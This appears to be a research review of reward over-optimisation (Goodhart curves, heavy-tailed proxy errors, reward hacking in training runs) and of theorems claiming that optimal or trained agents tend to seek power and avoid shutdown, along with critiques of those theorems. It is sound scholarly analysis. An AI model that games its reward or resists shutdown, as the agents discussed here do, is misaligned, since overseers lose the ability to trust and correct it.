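They optimised either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, and its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for $n$ = 1,000 and 10.0 for $n$ = 60,000.

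If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which is a KL of 4, or the best of about 147 responses. The gain falls to 0.66 by $n$ = 60,000 and to zero at a KL of 16. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak gain is 1.36, at a KL of 7.4.

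Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL whether the language model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

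The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries. When the penalty was weak, models did best after seeing only a quarter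 of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the fit is weak evidence for the reinforcement learning formula in particular.

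Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the data not fully determining the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by splitting all its probability between them, or by giving almost all of it to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small decision tree with a single recorded preference, neural networks trained by each of the three methods put substantial probability on paths outside the data.

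### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating post-training as a selection problem. The possible responses have independent gold rewards from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A policy sees the results of $M$ comparisons and then picks a relevant response. Its KL divergence from a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards can be at most $K$. Its expected gain $\Delta$ over the base policy satisfies

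$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof bounds $\Delta$ in two ways. First, for any positive $t$, a standard inequality between KL divergence and averages gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Minimising the right-hand side over $t$ gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so a policy that stays close to the base policy can't gain much, however good its information. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses to the prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $2pM$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

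Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons and one response in a thousand is relevant. The data then limit the gain to 3.58$\sigma$, and a KL of 6.4 is enough to reach that limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit only to 3.77$\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve gains of this order, even with noisy labels.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the $n$ at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses with Lambert's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

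With noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, it explained 95% to 96%. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, but $\log M$ was harder to rule out. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with noiseless labels (99.0% against 99.2% for best-of-n) and slightly better with noisy ones. The two curves have nearly the same shape over the range of $M$ tested, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

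Aouad and colleagues chose the best amount of optimisation separately for each proxy, so these fits test how the peak depends on the amount of data. Both methods also select from text that the starting model wrote. They did not update a language model's weights, and they leave testing that to future work.

The theory doesn't predict a fall in gold reward, either. In the proof that the bound is achievable, the proxy score of each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Expected proxy and gold rewards are then equal for every policy that uses the data, so optimising the proxy harder can't lower the expected gold reward. The gain levels off, and gold reward would fall only if the proxy were wrong in some more specific way.

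### Rare errors of enormous size

The proxy may give a few responses absurdly high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. It proves that some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the true reward stays about where it started.

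Suppose the chance that a response scores above $x$ is $1/x^3$. If a policy raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, its average score rises by about 1.5, and this requires a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If the chance of a score above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, a gain of about 1 from scores above 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 1, and targeting higher scores wouldn't reduce the KL divergence needed.

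A KL penalty is poor protection against heavy-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has light tails but no upper limit.

Rewards in a finite MDP are bounded, so strictly speaking they can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore tested whether reward models' scores look heavy-tailed in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and with Starling 7B-alpha, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

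They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base model's text, but the base model would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher than the base model's.

This is evidence, though not strong, against catastrophic errors in those two models. A sample of 30,000 will usually miss a response with a probability of one in a million, and a search may miss it too. The measurements are also of scores rather than errors, although Kwa and colleagues think heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too.

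Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem, because it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

### Ordinary errors in the wrong place

Light-tailed errors can still make the gold reward fall if they depend on the quality of the response. Gao and colleagues had already shown that in the simplest case, where the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the expected gold reward rises linearly with the proxy score. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, for example, a response that scores 2 above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward 1 above average.

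Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general condition for best-of-n. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at quantile $u$ of the proxy scores for a prompt, so that $u = 0.99$ marks the start of the top 1%. The expected true reward of the best of $n$ is then

$$V_n=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

As $n$ grows, the weight moves towards $u = 1$. With 64 responses, nearly half the winners come from the top 1%. Gui and colleagues prove that $V_n$ can fall only if $Q$ turns down somewhere. They also work out what happens for several kinds of error, assuming the true reward is bounded:

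| Error in the proxy score | True reward as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent of quality | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t, independent of quality | Returns to the starting average |
| Normal, with the widest spread on bad responses | Can end below the starting average |

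The last row needs neither heavy tails nor unfamiliar text. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where each answer is either right or wrong. If right answers have a mean score of $\mu_c$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates when $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

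$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 260 responses if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, and at about 7 if it is 1.5.

Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in public data, using 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model. They found few, all in code generation. But the data had only 32 responses per prompt, which limited the tests to a KL divergence of about 2.5, so they would have missed any downturn that starts beyond that point.

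They also ran a controlled experiment with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, using the same answers throughout. When a reward model called Tulu was given both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at the best of 64, with no clear fall afterwards. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at the best of 256. The fall nearly disappeared when they hid the question's content but kept its place in the input, so lack of information can't explain it. The unfamiliar format seems to have made the reward model's top scores unreliable.

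### Recent training runs

Gradient-based training still produces the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports runs in which the proxy was a score against a written rubric, and the gold score measured true quality on separate benchmarks. In the medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

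A legal-reasoning experiment seems to show much more damage at a tiny KL. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their hand-made proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. These are the results at three early checkpoints:

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
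|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

If these KL figures are for whole responses, they are hard to reconcile with the measured 16.7-point fall in accuracy from step 15 to step 45. The inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' $\sqrt{2K}$ limit applies to losses as well as gains. For a score of 0 or 1, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, so at a KL of 0.00725 accuracy can differ from the starting model's by at most $0.5\sqrt{2\times0.00725}$, or 6 percentage points. Given the KL at step 15, accuracy there could be at most 2 points above the starting level, so it could fall by only about 8 points between then and step 45.

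Sahoo and Shenk don't state the unit of the KL. If it is an average per token, a 200-token response has a total KL of about 1.5, which is large enough to allow the fall. The sample is also small, with correct answers falling from 42 to 28, and the KL comes from training batches rather than from these questions. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that true reward can collapse while a model's behaviour hardly changes.

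Accuracy eventually fell much further, from 50.0% before training to 7.2% at the end, on 320 other questions. Most responses no longer contained an answer, and the share with a properly formatted one fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but the proxy rewarded length and responses were limited to 256 tokens, so text that earned reward filled the space. Of the roughly 35 responses that still had a properly formatted answer, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% of such responses before training. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or ran out of room.

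### What turns the curve down

One formula helps to compare the explanations. If $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\text{true reward}] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(\text{true reward},\ \text{proxy reward}).$$

For a given prompt, weakening the penalty starts to lower the true reward exactly when the true and proxy rewards become negatively correlated across the current policy's responses.

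In the polytope account, over-optimisation happens once the policy no longer produces responses that score badly on both reward functions, and can raise one reward only by lowering the other. This can happen even when both reward functions are simple and free of noise.

In the selection account, the starting model already writes some bad responses that get high scores, and stronger optimisation selects them. Independent normal noise in the scores isn't enough to make true quality fall as optimisation increases, but heavy-tailed noise is, and so is greater noise in the scores of bad responses.

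Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to a third cause, which is that the language model starts to write text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they also attribute the fall to a dependence between error and quality.

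These accounts overlap. The polytope theorem holds for any two reward functions, including a proxy with strange errors on unfamiliar text, so it can describe such a fall without explaining why the proxy was wrong there. Some measurements could still separate the causes:

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| True reward at each quantile of proxy score, for the starting model's responses | A downturn near the top means that selection alone can cause a fall |
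| The same language model after reinforcement learning | A fall without such a downturn points to text that the starting model rarely writes |
| New labels on the current policy's text, compared with equally many on the old text | A larger benefit from the new text points to unfamiliarity |
| Response probabilities in a task with a short, fixed list of answers | A fall that begins as some probabilities approach zero, with the reward model equally accurate throughout, points to the polytope account |

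Researchers have made only some of these measurements. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score fell with best-of-n, where every candidate comes from the starting model and no response's probability reaches zero. The fall therefore doesn't require a hard boundary or a change in the network's weights. Unfamiliar responses could still be the cause, because the top response out of 60,000 may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Plots of gold score against proxy score looked similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which hints at a shared cause, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

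The evidence for unfamiliarity is more direct. Gui and colleagues produced a fall by changing only the format of the reward model's input. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same labels gave increasingly different scores as RLHF changed the text. In Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, moving half of the labels to the planner's own behaviour greatly reduced the damage from hard search.

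Nobody seems to have made the table's last measurement on a language model. The smooth curves are consistent with the polytope account, since an average over thousands of prompts would hide the corners in each prompt's path.

On current evidence, the rise and fall of true reward in language models was *observed but for another reason*. The finite theory correctly implies that true reward can rise and then fall as optimisation continues, but it would allow this even with a reward model that is equally accurate on all text. In the experiments, the start and steepness of the fall depended on the reward model's size and training data. Karwowski and colleagues' theorem reduces these influences to a single angle between the reward model and the true reward, which it takes as given. The verdict could change if someone tracked a trained policy's response probabilities and found that true reward began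 to fall where their path changed direction.

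## The theorem that most reward functions favour keeping options open

The best-known theorem on power-seeking is about all reward functions at once, whereas hackability and over-optimisation concern the relation between a true reward and a proxy. The theorem grew out of instrumental convergence, the claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others that intelligent agents with very different aims would tend to pursue power because it is useful for so many goals. Sceptics replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim for optimal policies in many finite MDPs. The proof relies on the structure of the environment and assumes nothing about instincts.

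### What an agent can do from each state

Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states instead of actions. A policy's visit distribution is the vector of its discounted visits to each state, so it is an occupancy measure that ignores actions. An agent has more options in a state if it can choose from more visit distributions there.

Suppose a robot at Start can either switch itself off permanently or enter Room A. From Room A it can go to Room B and back as often as it likes, but it can't return to Start. With gamma at 0.9, a robot that is off has only one visit distribution, 10 visits to Off. A robot in Room A has three:

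| Policy from Room A | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 10 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay there | 1 | 9 |
| Go back and forth | 5.26 | 4.74 |

POWER measures how well an agent in a given state could do, on average, over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest return available from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

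Let each state's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If Off has reward $r$, the robot's return there is $10r$. Subtracting $r$ and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 leaves $r$, so Off's POWER is the average of $r$, which is 1/2. From Room A, the robot does best by settling in whichever room has the higher reward, so the same calculation leaves the higher of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. With $n$ rooms to choose from, POWER would be $n/(n+1)$, which equals 1/2 when there is only one room and so no choice.

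### Shuffling the rewards

These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the only reward function gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, Off has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that tend to hold when rewards are shuffled among states. Each such shuffle is a state permutation, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that permutations can turn it into. A statement holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as contradict it, so "most" can mean exactly half.

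For the robot, only the rewards for Off, Room A and Room B matter, because every policy leaves Start immediately. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Switching off is best in the two where Off gets 10, and entering Room A is best in the other four.

The proof pairs each reward function that makes switching off the best choice with one in which the rewards for Off and Room A are swapped. After the swap, staying in Room A earns what being off used to earn, so entering Room A is better than switching off. No two reward functions share a partner, so those that favour Off cannot outnumber those that favour Room A.

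Turner and colleagues generalise this in two ways. One state has at least as much POWER as another for most reward functions if the visit distributions available in it include a copy of those available in the other, with the states relabelled. Moving towards the larger set of options is also optimal for most reward functions, under further conditions on which states the agent can reach by other routes. Both results hold at every discount rate.

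How strong the tendency is depends on the number of options. Suppose the robot can go straight from Start to any of $n$ rooms and stay there, or switch off. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the $n+1$ end states is equally likely to have the highest one. Shutdown is therefore best with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1},$$

which is 10% with nine rooms and 0.1% with 999.

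Discounting weakens the effect when the extra options are further away. In the original example, where Room B lies beyond Room A, switching off is best with probability $1/2-\gamma/6$ under uniform rewards. This probability is 35% when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and it approaches one third as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It approaches one half as $\gamma$ approaches 0, because a very short-sighted robot compares only Off with Room A.

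Turner and colleagues consider agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. They prove that, for any given end state, most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere. Their example is Pac-Man, where one move leads straight to a ghost and the others keep thousands of possible endings available. Most ways of assigning rewards to those endings make it best to avoid the ghost, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

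### Gaps in the theorem

The theorem applies to two sets of options only if one contains an exact relabelled copy of the other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can be hard to satisfy, especially when probabilities are irregular. Suppose one door leads the robot to either of two end states with equal probability. A second door lets it choose between three lotteries, each with its own two end states and odds of 51 to 49. The second door offers more choice, but relabelling the end states can't turn even odds into 51 to 49, so the theorem doesn't apply.

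Cycles cause similar trouble. Suppose one door leads to a single room where the robot can stay, and a second leads to a choice between a ring of two rooms and a ring of three, where the robot must circle forever in the ring it chooses. If one of these six rooms pays 1 and the rest pay 0, the second door gives a higher average reward in five of the six arrangements. But if four rooms pay 1 and two pay 0, the first door is strictly better in six of the 15 arrangements and the second in only five, so neither door is better for "most" reward functions.

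An agent also gains little POWER from moves it can undo. If two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

Turner and colleagues also prove that the action leading to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. The following layout gives the same figures as their example. From Start, a robot can go to a porch or straight to a hall. It can stay on the porch or continue to the hall, which leads to two rooms where it can stay. With gamma close to 1 and uniformly distributed rewards, the porch has a POWER of 3/4, because it gives access to three places to stay, and the hall has a POWER of 2/3. But going to the porch is optimal only if the porch has the highest reward of the three places, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise the robot should go straight to the hall, because going through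 the porch delays reaching the best room.

These results don't cover taking power from other agents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies with gamma near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't prove it. They also note that trained policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable.

### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses outcomes with some probability. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single permutation of the parameter makes it favour the second set whenever it previously favoured the first. The pairing argument then works as before. If $n$ different permutations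 do this and never produce the same parameter twice, the cases favouring the second set outnumber those favouring the first by at least $n$ to one.

In a version of Pac-Man with three endings (death, a cherry and an apple), there are six ways to assign three different rewards to the endings. An agent that always picks the ending with the highest reward survives in four of them, and so does an agent that always picks the lowest. An agent that always chooses death, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable.

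This result is much broader, but its conclusion can reverse depending on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose the player in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge dies unless its first action is to climb down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to the situation at the end of the game, most arrangements favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more situations. If rewards are assigned to the first action, most arrangements favour death, because four of the five available actions are deadly. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

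The result applies to reinforcement learning only if training produces a retargetable agent, meaning one capable enough that changing its reward can change where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge under any of the rewards they consider. They expect Go-Explore, which explores the game much more thoroughly, to be far more retargetable. If an agent stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere, swapping the two values would make it leave, provided it knew how to reach the sword.

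The other assumption is that training on different rewards gives agents different goals, which they then pursue in the real world. Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation. Even if it is true, the theorem describes a collection of agents trained on every arrangement of the rewards, while a company trains its model on particular rewards that it chose for a reason.

### Goals that training leaves open

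In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all goals consistent with the rewards an agent received during training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or avoid shutdown. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

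This fits a neural network better because nobody has to pick a training reward at random. Training leaves some of the agent's goals undetermined, for the same reason that behaviour on the open track couldn't reveal how the cart would act at a barrier. The counting now applies only to those undetermined goals.

How far this goes depends on how the agent values things it has never encountered. Suppose training gave the agent a fixed value for shutdown, and avoiding shutdown would let it choose between ten unfamiliar outcomes. If their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that shutdown is best is its own value to the tenth power:

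| Value of shutdown after training | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Training that makes an agent value shutdown highly can therefore outweigh a large number of alternatives. The assumption of independence may also fail for a network, because its parameters are shared and training it to avoid one way of evading its operators may make it avoid similar ways. Predicting a network's behaviour requires knowing which of the goals compatible with its training it tends to learn, which can't be inferred from the size of the compatible set.

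### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems give little support to the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes between something being useful for an agent's goals and the agent pursuing it regardless of the harm to others. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The fear depends on agents pursuing power to a catastrophic degree, while the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

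This objection is sound when someone uses the theorems to predict a catastrophe, and Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture to fill the gap. It has less force against the more modest claim that operators might have trouble correcting an AI's mistakes, whether or not the AI was trying to take over. The theorem would show this if it applied to trained systems, because it covers agents with harmless goals too. Thorstad reads it more narrowly, as a claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist shutdown.

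Another of the 2024 objections is that the theorems don't account for how designers choose rewards. A desirable reward function has many undesirable permutations, but designers don't pick among them at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem doesn't show this, though it may be true. Designers make particular kinds of mistakes, such as rewarding average speed instead of commuting time, and these mistakes, described in the sections on reward hacking, don't resemble a random exchange of rewards between states.

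Thorstad also objects that the theorems model agents with little moral understanding or motivation. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to exploit rewards also appeared well behaved in chats after safety training, but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. The theorem also doesn't assume that agents lack moral understanding. It covers reward functions that give harmful states a very low reward, though these are only a few of the many it covers.

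#### Dreamland

A more ingenious objection relies on the counting argument itself. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

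A defender of the theorem then faces a dilemma. If real agents would go to Dreamland, designers can easily make them harmless. If they would instead see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, the number of states doesn't determine what they do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its basis.

The arithmetic is right. With two ordinary rooms and 98 Dreamland states, all equally available, a Dreamland state has the highest reward in 98% of arrangements. If all the Dreamland states must have the same reward, they have the highest reward in only one third of arrangements, the same as for the single Off state.

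The best reply is to accept the second option and say that only differences an agent might care about should count. This is reasonable, because goals about the outside world probably distinguish between more of the outcomes available to a running agent than between ways of counting sheep. But the conclusion then depends on an assumption about what agents care about, which the theorem was supposed to avoid. Dreamland shows only that counting states can't settle whether a capable agent would accept shutdown.

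#### Other people's values

Thorstad's 2026 objection is the most damaging for predictions about neural networks. An agent in the eight-state environment from Turner and colleagues' paper that values shutdown at 3 and the other states at 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1 prefers to shut down. If we ignore discounting and consider every possible arrangement of those eight values, shutdown is strictly best in only about 19% of them. But the agent still shuts down because it acts on the values it has, and agents with the other 81% of arrangements may never exist.

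The shuffled values would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the helpful person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder as options raises the share of arrangements that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, without making the person any more dangerous.

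Ordinary text generation supports this objection. Treat every finished response as an end state with its own reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per response, only about one in 50,000 possible responses stops before the limit. Most reward functions therefore make a full-length response best, and nearly all such responses are gibberish. Chatbots usually stop far sooner and write sense. The theorem still holds, because developers reward readable answers, and shuffling those rewards among the responses would almost always give the highest one to gibberish. But we can learn little about a model trained on one reward function from what most reward functions favour.

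However, the objection doesn't show that trained agents will have good values. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect. That is an empirical claim about training, and the example of the old lady assumes a person whose moral education worked.

### Power when the goal is unknown

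In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responds to this kind of scepticism by asking how much of the claim is still true. The paper replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree, in which an agent makes choices until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, using a utility function that gives each outcome a value. A "random" agent has a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

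A lottery here is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and having more power means being able to bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways and proves how often a random agent would choose the more powerful of two positions:

| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and more | More than half the time |
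| A set of lotteries that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Almost always |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least half the time |
| A set that extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | More than half the time |

The first two rows don't depend on relabelling, so they avoid part of the objection about permuted values. An agent whose options have expanded in every direction can do better whatever it wants, unless it is indifferent to everything. It may accept some risk to gain those options. If an agent values shutdown at 0.5 and the best outcome available by staying on at 0.9, it would accept up to a 44% chance of an outcome worth 0.

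The trouble is that real choices rarely expand an agent's options in every direction, because gaining one option usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and gets one of the other nine at random. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. These are the expected utilities for two kinds of agent:

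| Position | Satisfied with every outcome but one | Satisfied with only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.11 |
| Triple the chance of one outcome | 0.92 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid its worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of its favourite. To judge which position offers more power in a way that predicts an agent's behaviour, we need to know something about its goals.

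Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is most predictable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. In a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources, the results may have little predictive value.

Tarsney also leaves open whether gaining power requires taking it from others. In one example, a group of friends order a pizza, and each would go along with anyone else's choice of toppings, so each has absolute power over the toppings without taking any from the others. Power becomes competitive when agents want different things and won't give way.

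Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Tarsney uses a random utility function to represent the ignorance of an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems have random goals, and is unsure whether alignment will turn out to be hard. A developer who chose the training data and the rewards knows much more than this observer, so an agent with random goals is a poor starting point for predicting what the developer's model will do.

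### Turner's reassessment

Turner has since joined the critics. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls both papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets the thousands of hours spent on power-seeking theorems. Turner blames the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek to maximise reward, and argues that reward is better understood as a tool for controlling how strongly training changes a network. In Turner's view, the first paper makes this mistake strongly, because it treats the reward function as the trained agent's goal. The second makes it less strongly, since it also considers learned policies, and Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that capable trained agents don't necessarily optimise their reward.

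The 2024 essay also uses an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to explain why counting fails for neural networks. A network can learn to add four-digit numbers from a sample of sums, even though an enormous number of functions fit the sample perfectly and give arbitrary answers to all other sums. Each new sum has about 20,000 possible answers, so a function picked at random from those that fit would almost always be wrong. The network learns to add because it has an inductive bias towards some of these functions, and a count of functions leaves this bias out.

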